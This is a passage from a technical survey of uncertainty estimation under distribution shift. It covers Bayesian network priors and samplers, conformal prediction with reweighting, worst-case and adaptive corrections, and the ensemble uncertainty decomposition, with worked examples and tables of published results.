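Sharpening the posterior has a similar effect. A cold posterior is proportional to $[p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)]^{1/T}$ with a temperature $T$ below 1, and concentrates on the best-fitting settings as $T$ approaches zero. This is different from temperature scaling, which acts on a classifier's scores. On MNIST digits with strong noise, an ordinary network was right about 60% of the time and a single HMC sample only about 20%, and a temperature of 0.001 closed the gap. When Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tried more corruptions, cold posteriors helped against some kinds of noise but worsened results on brightened and striped digits, with no significant gain on average.

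### Priors that shrink the unused weights

Since the unwanted randomness comes from the prior, one remedy is to change the prior. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed one called EmpCov for the first layer:

$$p(w^{1}) = \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Along a direction in which the inputs vary a great deal, the weights can be large. Along a direction in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so the weights stay near zero. For convolutional layers, $\Sigma$ describes patches. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

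With a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised HMC's accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. On CIFAR-10, EmpCov made HMC competitive with deep ensembles, including on log-likelihood and expected calibration error, but HMC still did worse than ordinary training on images with altered contrast.

EmpCov hardly helped the convolutional MNIST network with brightness and fog, which change the average pixel value. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel changes a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of its weights, and EmpCov does not keep this sum small. A second prior, SumFilter, keeps it small and made HMC at least as good as ordinary training on all the MNIST corruptions except impulse noise and one that reduces digits to their edges. SumFilter had no such benefit against Gaussian noise.

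Neither prior protects against a misleading feature that varied in training. In one test, ten added pixels revealed the correct label in every training image but not in the test images. With a convolutional network, HMC scored 64.3% with the normal prior and 64.4% with EmpCov, well below a deep ensemble's 73.0%. EmpCov allowed large weights on the added pixels because they varied strongly in training.

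### Whether the prior is to blame

Defenders of Bayesian inference can reply that the averaging worked correctly and the prior was wrong. Using an independent normal prior means believing that corner pixels matter as much as central ones. Anyone who believed this and had seen only black corners ought to be unsure about a digit with bright corners. Ordinary training succeeds because it sets unused weights to zero by default, which happens to suit corner pixels. The results with EmpCov support this reply, since EmpCov changes only the prior and removes much of the damage.

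This reply, however, makes robustness depend on choosing a prior that suits the shift. General-purpose priors did not work. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues varied the width of the normal prior without closing the gap to ordinary training, and Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that no heavy-tailed prior they tried solved the problem. EmpCov and SumFilter each work for particular kinds of damage, which the user has to anticipate.

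A prior that ignores unfamiliar directions can make prediction intervals too narrow, a risk that accuracy on corrupted digits does not reveal. Suppose the true weights in the two-weight example are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. At the unfamiliar input (1, −1), the true average answer is 1. The normal prior gives a 95% interval for that average of about −2.8 to 2.8, which contains it. EmpCov gives a very narrow interval around 0, which does not. Ignoring the corner of an image is right when the task is to identify a digit, because the corner is unrelated to which digit the image shows. But a patient's kidney function may greatly change a drug's effect, even if every patient in the trial had healthy kidneys. Only knowledge of the problem can distinguish the two cases, since the training data look the same in both.

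### Samplers and approximations since 2025

Later work has mostly tried to make sampling cheaper. In March 2025, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, addressed the tendency of stochastic-gradient samplers to produce networks that are too similar. They write each matrix of weights as a product of three,

$$W = PVQ,$$

and sample the three factors separately. The network can represent the same functions as before, but a step in the factors moves $W$ farther and in different directions. After sampling, one multiplies the factors together again, so predictions cost no more.

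The new sampler, started from one of the HMC study's saved networks, produced predictions almost as varied as HMC's. Their disagreement score was 0.339, compared with 0.347 for HMC and 0.162 for the same sampler without the extra factors.

Kim and colleagues trained their method on CIFAR-10 and tested it on several shifted datasets, including CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, which are later collections of similar photographs. The table gives the error rates.

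| Test images | Sampler without extra factors | Parameter-expanded sampler |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 27.7% | 25.7% |
| STL | 30.6% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 29.2% | 28.7% |

The advantage persists on new photographs but shrinks to half a point on corrupted ones, less than the variation between runs. The main comparison includes only other stochastic-gradient samplers. Kim and colleagues say that deep ensembles usually do better than such samplers when training time doesn't matter, so the results are not evidence against the ensemble's lead under corruption.

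Another approach combines sampling with ensembles. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) adapts one such method to mini-batches, running several chains that each start from a trained network. The unused weights therefore start near zero. A chain that ran long enough would still return them to the prior, so with a standard prior, some of the robustness may depend on stopping early.

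Ensembles still do best in comparisons of approximations that need less computation. On CIFAR-100-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-100, *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that deep ensembles performed best at every level of corruption. The paper's curved version of the Laplace approximation gave better probabilities than Monte Carlo dropout and nearly matched the ensemble's expected calibration error under mild and moderate corruption.

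The best method can depend on the measure. In tests on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) found that Monte Carlo dropout had the highest accuracy under moderate and severe noise. Under the most severe noise, a Laplace approximation had the best Brier score despite much lower accuracy, which is another reason not to infer coverage from accuracy.

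### Newer priors

For most practical approximations, swapping one simple prior for another makes little difference on unshifted data. Cheng and colleagues tried normal, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors with several methods on three image datasets, and found that the choice of method and the posterior's temperature usually mattered more than the prior. They did not test under distribution shift, where how a prior treats unused weights matters most.

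*Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues, 2026) addresses unused weights with a spike-and-slab prior, which gives each weight a probability $1 - \pi$ of being exactly zero and otherwise draws it from a normal distribution. An unused weight still keeps its prior, but that prior now puts most of its probability on zero. If $\pi$ is 0.1, the disturbance from 100 bright corner pixels has a standard deviation of about 0.32 instead of 1.

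Standard HMC cannot sample from this prior because it requires a smooth density, and the prior has a spike at zero. Arnstad and colleagues instead let each weight move in a straight line and reverse at random times. A weight that reaches zero stays there for a random time, and the fraction of time it spends at zero estimates the posterior probability that it is zero. On MNIST, the sampler mostly set the weights of uninformative pixels to zero, and the sparse networks could be more robust to noisy inputs than dense ones. The experiments use small networks, and the samples are exact only while certain numerical bounds hold.

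*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes almost the opposite remedy, a prior that changes with the test inputs so that predictions become less certain far from the training data. It argues that if an input feature hardly varied during training, uncertainty should rise when the test data contain a new value of that feature. The paper reports better accuracy, calibration and robustness than existing methods on real and synthetic covariate shifts. This adaptive prior suits features that might matter, like kidney function in the drug trial, while the spike-and-slab prior suits irrelevant ones, like the corner pixels.

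## The case for conformal calibration corrected for the shift

Deep ensembles and Bayesian networks take the width of an interval from the model itself. An ensemble misses the errors that all its members share, and a Bayesian interval depends on a prior that may not suit the problem. Supporters of conformal prediction therefore do not trust a model's own estimate of its uncertainty. They set the width from the model's errors on held-out cases.

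Held-out errors reflect noise, bias and variance together, so conformal calibration doesn't need to estimate each part. It does need an explicit assumption that the new cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones. A shift breaks this assumption, so supporters propose correcting for the shift using whatever is known about the new data.

### Split conformal prediction and the rank argument

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction in the 1990s. The original version, full conformal prediction, refits the model for every candidate answer, which is usually too slow for a neural network. Split conformal prediction, which the earlier example with 999 held-out errors used, fits the model once on part of the data and keeps $n$ other cases for measuring errors. If $\alpha$ is the permitted rate of misses, it has three steps:

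1. Compute a score for each held-out case, such as the absolute error $|y - \mu(x)|$.
2. Let $k$ be $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, and let the threshold $q$ be the $k$-th smallest score. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the threshold is infinite.
3. For a new input, include every answer whose score is at most $q$.

Suppose the held-out errors are the integers from 1 to 9, and the nominal level is 80%. Then $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the threshold is 8 and the interval is the prediction plus or minus 8.

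Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give the standard proof of the guarantee. If the new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking, as long as there are no ties. The new score is at most $q$ exactly when it is among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$ scores. Therefore

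$$P\{Y \in C(X)\} = \frac{k}{n+1},$$

which is at least $1-\alpha$ and less than $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$. Ties can only raise coverage.

The proof does not require the model to be accurate or its probabilities to be calibrated. A bad model has large held-out errors and therefore wide intervals. The score can include a model's own uncertainty estimate. For example, dividing each error by an ensemble's standard deviation gives wider intervals where the members disagree, while the held-out data determine the overall scale. Conformal calibration can therefore be added to the methods of the previous sections.

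The guarantee holds on average over possible held-out samples. Coverage varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$. At a nominal level of 95%, this is 2.2 percentage points with 100 held-out cases and 0.7 points with 1,000. With fewer than 19 cases, a 95% interval is always infinite.

### The jackknife+

Split conformal prediction sets aside some of the training data to measure errors, so the model trains on less. The jackknife+ avoids this by leaving out only one training case at a time. For each case $i$, one trains a model $\mu_{-i}$ on all the others and computes its error $R_i$ on case $i$. For a new input $x$, the upper end of the interval is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ values $\mu_{-i}(x) + R_i$, and the lower end is the $k$-th largest of the $n$ values $\mu_{-i}(x) - R_i$.

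Suppose four models predict 10, 11, 12 and 13 for a new input, and their errors on the cases left out were 1, 4, 2 and 1. At a nominal level of 80%, $k$ is 4. The upper values are 11, 15, 14 and 14, and the lower values are 9, 7, 10 and 12, so the interval runs from 7 to 15. It allows for the size of past errors and for the differences between the refitted models.

The guarantee is weaker than for split conformal prediction. With exchangeable data, coverage is at least $1-2\alpha$, or 90% for a nominal level of 95%, although in practice it is usually close to the nominal level. Training $n$ networks usually takes too much compute, so a variant called CV+ leaves out larger groups of cases and trains only one model per group.

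### Reweighting the held-out errors

Tibshirani and colleagues correct for covariate shift by giving each held-out error a weight

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the old and new inputs. A kind of patient who is three times as common in the new clinic has a weight of 3.

To see why this works, imagine $n+1$ cases of which $n$ come from the old distribution and one from the new, without knowing which one. The probability of the inputs if case $i$ is the new one is proportional to

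$$p(x_1)\,p(x_2)\cdots p(x_{n+1}) \times \frac{q(x_i)}{p(x_i)}.$$

The first part is the same for every $i$, and so is the probability of the answers given the inputs. The chance that case $i$ is the new one is therefore $w(x_i)$ divided by the sum of all $n+1$ weights. Without a shift, all the weights are equal and each case has a chance of $1/(n+1)$, as in the rank argument.

The threshold is now the smallest error for which the weights of all errors up to and including it add up to at least 80% of the total weight. The total includes the test point's weight. The test point's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The table applies this rule to the nine errors from 1 to 9.

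| Weight of errors 1 to 6 | Weight of errors 7 to 9 | Weight of test point | Share of weight up to error 8 | Share up to error 9 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 90% | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 67% | 83% | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 57% | 71% | Infinite |

In the second row, cases with large errors have become more common, so the interval widens. In the third row, the test point alone has 6/21 (29%) of the weight, so the held-out errors cannot reach 80% of the total and the interval is the entire number line.

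Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, computed held-out errors on another quarter, and created a shift by resampling the rest to favour certain values of two of the five inputs. Ordinary split conformal intervals with a nominal level of 90% covered an average of 90.2% of test points without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting the held-out errors by the true density ratio raised average coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

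Coverage varied more from trial to trial with weights, because a few heavily weighted errors then determine the threshold. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The nine errors in the second row of the table have an effective sample size of about 6.8, meaning they are equivalent to about 6.8 equally weighted errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that coverage can become very unstable if the effective sample size is small.

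The guarantee also requires that every kind of new input could have occurred among the held-out inputs, because weights cannot replace missing cases. *KMM-CP* (2026) lists this condition as an assumption of the theorem by Tibshirani and colleagues.

For label shift, each case's weight is the frequency of its label after the shift divided by that label's frequency before. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits this extension to Podkopaev and Ramdas. In the earlier pneumonia example, where the disease rises from 0.1% to 5% of patients, pneumonia cases have a weight of 50 and the others a weight of 0.95.

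The same reweighting works for the jackknife+. Prinster and colleagues introduced this version in 2022. As *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes, it places the test point's weight at minus infinity for the lower end of the interval and at plus infinity for the upper end. In the example with four models, doubling the test point's weight to 2 leaves the four upper values with only 4/6 of the total weight, less than the required 80%, so the interval becomes infinite in both directions. With correct weights, the coverage guarantee is again $1-2\alpha$.

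### Badly estimated weights

In practice nobody knows the true density ratio, but one can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, for example by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and converting its probabilities into ratios. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) notes that the original guarantee requires known weights and that Lei and Candès extended it to approximate weights in 2021.

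The cost of an error in the weights follows from the total variation bound. Estimated weights $\hat w$, scaled to average 1 over the old inputs, are exactly right for some other shift. Coverage is at least 95% on the distribution that this other shift would produce, and the total variation distance between that distribution and the real one limits the loss:

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\,E_p\bigl|\hat w(X) - w(X)\bigr|.$$

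Suppose half of the held-out patients are young, with errors of standard deviation 1, and half are old, with errors of standard deviation 2. In the new clinic, 80% of patients are old. The table shows how misestimating this share affects a 90% interval, assuming normal errors and a large held-out sample.

| Estimated share of old patients | Guaranteed coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (correct) | 90% | 90% |
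| 60% | 70% | 87% |
| 50% (same as no weighting) | 60% | 85% |
| 20% | 30% | 74% |

An estimate of the density ratio that captures only part of the shift still recovers some of the lost coverage, but one that adjusts the weights in the wrong direction is worse than no correction. That mistake is easy to avoid with two groups. Estimating the ratio is much harder for photographs, which have thousands of pixel values.

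Even perfect weights cannot correct for a change in the relation between input and answer. For example, a new blood pressure cuff that reads two units too high produces larger errors for every patient, and reweighting the old errors cannot account for the increase.

### Widening for the worst case

An analyst who cannot estimate the shift may still be willing to assume a limit on its size. If no kind of case becomes more than five times as frequent, neither do the cases that an interval misses, so an interval that misses 1% of old cases misses at most 5% of new ones. To guarantee 95% coverage, the analyst uses the 99% quantile of the absolute held-out errors instead of the 95% quantile. For normal errors with standard deviation 1, this widens the interval from ±1.96 to ±2.58.

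Cauchois and colleagues developed a method for shifts with a bounded f-divergence, one of a family of measures of how far two distributions differ. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, summarize it as replacing $\alpha$ with a smaller, fixed value $\alpha_\rho$ that is safe for every shift up to size $\rho$.

Guaranteeing coverage under every shift of a given size can require very wide intervals. One example is a limit of 0.5 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which belongs to this family. If the errors are normal with standard deviation 1, this limit is just large enough to include a shift of their mean by 1, and an interval of ±2.65 would have 95% coverage under that shift. But the limit also allows a shift that mostly adds cases outside the interval, and guaranteeing 95% coverage under that shift requires an interval of about ±4.9. Estimating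 such an extreme quantile without further assumptions would also take more than a million held-out errors.

The held-out data do not determine the limit either. As Gibbs and Candès point out, the method has no data from which to estimate the size of the shift. If the real shift exceeds the limit, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Fixed weights for data that drift

Sometimes one knows only that recent cases resemble the next one more than old cases do. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* handles this with weights between 0 and 1 that the analyst fixes in advance. Its bound on coverage is

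$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{1 + \sum_i w_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the data and the same data after case $i$ swaps places with the test case. Giving small weights to cases with a large $d_i$ reduces the possible loss.

Suppose the 100 most recent of 1,000 held-out cases have a distance of 0.02 and the rest have a distance of 0.3. With equal weights, a nominal 95% interval is guaranteed only 68% coverage. Cutting each older case's weight from 1 to 0.01 raises the guarantee to 91% but reduces the effective sample size to about 119. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* suggests using a window of recent cases or weights that decay gradually with age, at a rate based on what is known about the drift.

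These weights discount evidence that is likely to be misleading, whereas density ratios reproduce the new distribution. If the data are exchangeable, coverage is still at least 95%. The bound shows why recent cases deserve more weight, but it rarely gives a usable number because the distances are usually unknown. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) points out that if the weights are chosen from the data, the distances have to be conditional on the weights and cannot be computed from a single stream of data.

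### Adaptive conformal inference

If the correct answer arrives after each prediction, one can watch coverage directly and adjust the intervals. Gibbs and Candès do this by changing the miss rate used to build them. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ the rate used at time $t$, and $\text{err}_t$ equal to 1 if the interval missed the answer and 0 otherwise. The update is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

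where the step size $\gamma$ sets the speed of the adjustment. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.005, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.00475 and makes the next interval wider. Each success raises it by 0.00025, so one miss outweighs 19 successes. Starting from 0.05, eleven misses in a row bring $\alpha_t$ below zero, and the next interval is infinite.

The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. Adding up the updates over $T$ predictions and rearranging gives

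$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{T\gamma}.$$

The numerator is bounded. When $\alpha_t$ is below 0, the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises. When it is above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so $\alpha_t$ falls. The maximum difference between the actual and target miss rates therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. At these settings, it is 19 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.9 points after 10,000.

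Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock market volatility at a nominal level of 90%. Each day they refitted a standard volatility model to the previous 1,250 trading days, and they measured coverage over moving windows of 500 days. They show four of the twelve stocks they tested, chosen because the intervals with a fixed $\alpha_t$ clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, those intervals lost coverage during the 2008 financial crisis, while the coverage of the adaptive intervals stayed within the variation expected by chance. The adaptive method also performed well on the other eight stocks.

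The guarantee applies only to average coverage over time, so a useless mixture of infinite and empty intervals could satisfy it. With a larger step size, the intervals adapt to a shift faster, but their widths are less stable. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up, proves bounds for shorter periods. Unlike an earlier result of this kind, it does not assume that the size of the shift is known, that the data follow a hidden Markov model or that the prediction model is never refitted. It still requires the distribution of the scores to be reasonably smooth.

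The method also needs a label after every prediction, because it cannot adjust for misses that nobody has observed. It therefore suits predictions of a stock's volatility, which is public the next day, better than predictions of a patient's five-year survival. It also suits robots and other controlled systems, which soon observe the outcomes they predicted. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses the same update for safety analysis with world models, networks that predict how an environment will develop.

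### Coverage during the COVID-19 pandemic

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) measured how much a real shift harms ordinary split conformal prediction. The study uses eight classification tasks from one company supply-chain dataset, such as predicting the payment terms of an order. Lee trained gradient-boosted decision trees on records from before February 2020, used half of the records from February to July 2020 for calibration, and tested on records from after July 2020. The nominal coverage level was 90%, and each figure is an average over 50 models with different random seeds.

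| Task | Number of labels | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Delivery terms, by item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Delivery terms, by order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

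Each task had at least 35,000 calibration cases, so a small sample cannot explain the losses. In a comparison that used only records from 2018 and 2019, coverage fell by at most 2 points.

The same change of period had very different effects because the models relied on different features. Two of the three worst models depended mainly on a document number whose values rarely appeared in both the old and new records. On the three worst tasks, the models' predictions became more confident as coverage collapsed, so monitoring for rising uncertainty alone would have missed the problem. Standard tests for distribution shift raised an alarm on all eight tasks, so they did not separate the harmless cases from the disastrous ones.

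Lee proposes the top feature's share of total feature importance as a warning sign. Its rank correlation with the loss of coverage was 0.83 on these tasks and 0.85 after adding eight tasks from other fields. The correlation was much weaker for random forests (0.30) and neural networks (0.43). Lee calls the suggested threshold of 40% exploratory.

Adaptive conformal inference recovered much of the coverage, with gains of 48 to 72 points on the three worst tasks. For sales group, however, the prediction sets grew to 74% to 89% of the 459 labels. For shipping condition, they held about 30% of the 45 labels, which Lee still considers usable. Retraining every three months did not solve the problem either. In a test with a single random seed, it raised coverage by 19 points for shipping condition but only from 0% to 2.2% for sales group.

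### A language model on harder questions

Language models show a similar loss when the questions become harder. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal thresholds to decide how many answers a language model generates for each question during training. The model generates several answers, and the prediction set contains the most frequent ones, up to a threshold fitted on questions with known answers.

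The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, trained and calibrated on the school-level arithmetic problems of GSM8K at a nominal level of 88%. It then applied the same threshold to different questions.

| Test questions | Coverage |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, same kind of problem | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 83.6% |
| MATH-500, mixed competition mathematics | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 70.4% |

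Each test used at most 400 questions, so the standard errors are roughly 2 to 3 points, far smaller than the fall of 17.5 points. Another table in *C-GRPO* gives a target of 84% for GSM8K, which leaves some doubt about the nominal level but not about the decline. Fayyazi and colleagues also report that coverage stayed above the total variation bound in every row. This only weakly supports the bound, because they estimated the distances from a few features of the questions, such as how often the model solved them.

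### Calibrating on unlabelled target images

When new inputs are plentiful but unlabelled, calibrating on the classifier's own labels for them fails in its simplest form, as *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* shows. The score measures how far a label falls behind the strongest alternative, so the classifier's top label always has the lowest score. Treating that label as correct makes every error look small. The resulting threshold is so low that no prediction set contains more than one label, and coverage therefore cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy.

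The paper's own method keeps the classifier's top label when the classifier is confident and substitutes a random label otherwise. Random labels usually have high scores, so they raise the threshold and enlarge the prediction sets. The method uses labelled data from the old distribution to choose how uncertain the classifier must be before a random label is substituted.

The experiments changed the contrast, brightness and position of images and added noise. The table shows coverage at a nominal level of 80%, with the average number of labels per set in brackets. Averages below 1 occur because some sets are empty. The method in the last column uses real labels from the shifted images, which the other methods do not have.

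| Test images | Ordinary split conformal | Top labels treated as correct | Partly random labels | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mild shift | 75.9% (0.9) | 70.0% (0.8) | 90.1% (1.5) | 80.2% (1.0) |
| CIFAR-10, strong shift | 30.0% (0.8) | 29.1% (0.8) | 78.4% (4.8) | 80.0% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100, mild shift | 75.4% (4.5) | 42.0% (0.8) | 93.1% (15.2) | 79.6% (5.8) |
| MNIST, strong shift | 23.9% (0.4) | 33.4% (0.8) | 52.5% (2.3) | 80.3% (5.5) |
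| CIFAR-10.1, new photographs | 66.2% (0.9) | 62.5% (0.8) | 91.8% (2.3) | 80.1% (1.4) |

Partly random labels prevented most of the coverage loss on CIFAR-10, but the method can also produce sets that are too large or that omit the true label too often. On mildly shifted CIFAR-100 images, its sets were more than twice as large as necessary. On strongly shifted MNIST digits, every set contained the classifier's top label, but 47% of the sets omitted the true one. The rate of such omissions cannot be estimated from unlabelled images alone. The paper's theorem therefore guarantees less coverage than the nominal level, and the shortfall depends on the classifier's loss on the new images.

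The method also scales poorly with the number of classes. On ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet, prediction sets with a nominal level of 90% had 99% coverage but contained an average of 508 of the 1,000 classes, compared with 145 when the calibration used real labels.

### A small labelled sample and an audit model

A few hundred labelled cases from the new distribution are enough to restore marginal coverage, because they can serve as the held-out data, but coverage within groups can still be poor. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use some of the labelled cases to train an audit model to predict whether the original model is right about a given input. They use its output to adjust the original model's probabilities, then calibrate the result on the remaining labelled cases. In a second version,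 they use the audit model to group inputs by reliability and aim for 90% coverage in each group.

The test used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which a classifier looks for tumours. The classifier was trained on images from one hospital, and 10% of the test images came from another. The nominal coverage level was 90%. In the table, an image is unreliable if the original model misclassified most of its 50 nearest neighbours. All methods used 2,000 labelled images from the mixed distribution.

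| Method | Coverage, all images | Coverage, unreliable images | Average labels per set, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | 90.1% | 24.1% | 1.04 |
| Retrained classifier, then split conformal | 90.2% | 91.1% | 1.13 |
| Audited, adjusted probabilities | 89.9% | 89.7% | 1.03 |
| Audited, by reliability group | 90.2% | 87.9% | 1.06 |

Ordinary calibration reached its nominal coverage overall but still missed three quarters of the unreliable images, because the many easy images raised the average. Retraining the classifier on the same labelled data fixed this as well as auditing did, but produced slightly larger prediction sets.

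In the CIFAR-10 test, 10% of the images had severely altered contrast. With 2,000 labelled images, the audited method with adjusted probabilities raised coverage on unreliable images from 46% to 89%, but the average set grew from 1.9 labels to 3.5. On the unreliable images alone, the average set contained 8.3 of the ten labels. Retraining produced larger sets, averaging 5.6 labels across all images, and covered 81% of the unreliable images. Audit models are harder to train on less data. With 500 labelled Camelyon17 images, the version with adjusted probabilities covered only 79% of unreliable images.

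### What each method must know about the target data

Every correction replaces exchangeability with some other knowledge. The table lists what each method needs for a nominal level of 95%.

| Method | What one must know about the target data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | That they are exchangeable with the held-out data | At least 95% |
| Jackknife+ | That they are exchangeable with the training data | At least 90% |
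| Weighted split conformal | The ratio of new to old input densities, and that only the inputs change | At least 95% with correct weights |
| Weighted jackknife+ | The same | At least 90% with correct weights |
| Worst-case widening | An upper limit on the size of the shift | At least 95% within the limit |
| Fixed weights | Which held-out cases resemble the target data most | 95% minus a usually unknown loss |
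| Adaptive conformal inference | The correct answer after each prediction | 95% on average in the long run |
| Pseudo-calibration | Unlabelled inputs | 95% minus a loss that depends on the classifier |
| Audited conformal prediction | A small labelled sample | At least 95% over all cases |

Without labels, the guarantee always depends on an assumption that the target inputs alone cannot confirm. For example, unlabelled inputs can show that patients have become older, but not that a drug has stopped working for them.

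### Whether very wide intervals are useful

One objection is that an infinite interval, or a set of 340 labels, gives the user no information. A doctor learns nothing from an interval that includes every possible blood pressure. If conformal methods keep their coverage only by giving such answers, the guarantee has little practical value.

Supporters reply that an infinite interval accurately reflects a lack of evidence. In the third row of the nine-error example, the held-out data contain too little evidence about cases like the new one to support a finite 80% interval. A threshold of 9 would look more useful, but its stated level would be unjustified. A system can also send cases with infinite intervals to a person, but a narrow interval that is wrong would not prompt that review. Without the correction, the sales group model produced smaller sets, but they missed the right label 88% of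 the time.

This reply is convincing when the width reflects a lack of information. On strongly shifted MNIST digits, even calibration with real labels needed 5.5 of the ten labels for 80% coverage, so that classifier could not have reached that coverage with much smaller sets. The reply is less convincing when the width comes from the correction itself. The sets of 508 ImageNet labels were about three and a half times as large as those calibrated with real labels, and the worst-case interval of ±4.9 was nearly twice as wide as the shift in that example required.

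Some intervals are infinite only because there is too little held-out data. In the nine-error example, ten times as many held-out cases with the same mixture of errors and weights would reduce the test point's share from 29% to 4%, and the threshold would return to 9. Infinite intervals always contain the true value, so a fair evaluation reports how many there are and how wide the finite ones are.

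Calibration cannot make a model's scores more informative. Two methods that apply the same threshold to the same scores produce identical sets, even if they chose the threshold differently. In the pseudo-calibration experiments, sets calibrated with partly random labels and sets calibrated with real labels differed in average size by at most about 0.01 labels when both had 80% coverage. Getting smaller sets at the same coverage requires a better model, whose scores rank the true label higher.

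## The case for a stronger single model

Ensembles, Bayesian averaging and conformal calibration largely take a model's errors as given and estimate their size. Another view is that effort should go into reducing the errors, because uncertainty estimates stay reliable under a shift mainly when the predictions stay accurate. If so, a larger network, a better architecture or more pretraining (training on a large general dataset before the task itself) should help more than a method for measuring uncertainty.

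When every prediction set contains exactly one label, coverage equals accuracy, so a more accurate model has higher coverage. A better classifier also tends to rank the true label higher when its first choice is wrong, so its larger sets are more likely to include that label.

If an ensemble copes with a shift only because it predicts better than its members, a single network that predicts equally well should cope equally well. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), using ensembles of ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and more than 200 single networks from earlier studies. Their shifted images included CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which repeat the original collection procedures with new photographs; CINIC-10, which has the ten CIFAR-10 classes but takes its pictures from ImageNet; and the corrupted sets CIFAR-10-C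 and ImageNet-C.

### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty in two

The test needs a way to separate the members' disagreement from their individual doubts. For a prediction with probabilities $p_k$, Abe and colleagues measure uncertainty as

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

This is the chance that two labels drawn independently from the prediction differ. It is 0 when one label has all the probability and 0.9 when ten labels share it equally.

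Let $p_{m,k}$ be the probability that member $m$ of $M$ gives to label $k$, and $\bar p_k$ the average over members. The variance between members for that label is the average square minus the square of the average:

$$v_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_{m,k}^2 - \bar p_k^2.$$

Solving for $\bar p_k^2$ and substituting it into the ensemble's uncertainty gives

$$U(\bar p) = 1 - \sum_k \bar p_k^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m)}_{\text{average single-model uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_k v_k}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

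The three classifiers that earlier disagreed about an odd photograph, two predicting truck and one predicting ship, illustrate this. Each has low uncertainty on its own (0.06, 0.06 and 0.18, an average of 0.10). The ensemble's uncertainty is 0.49, so the other 0.39, or about 80%, comes from their disagreement (diversity).

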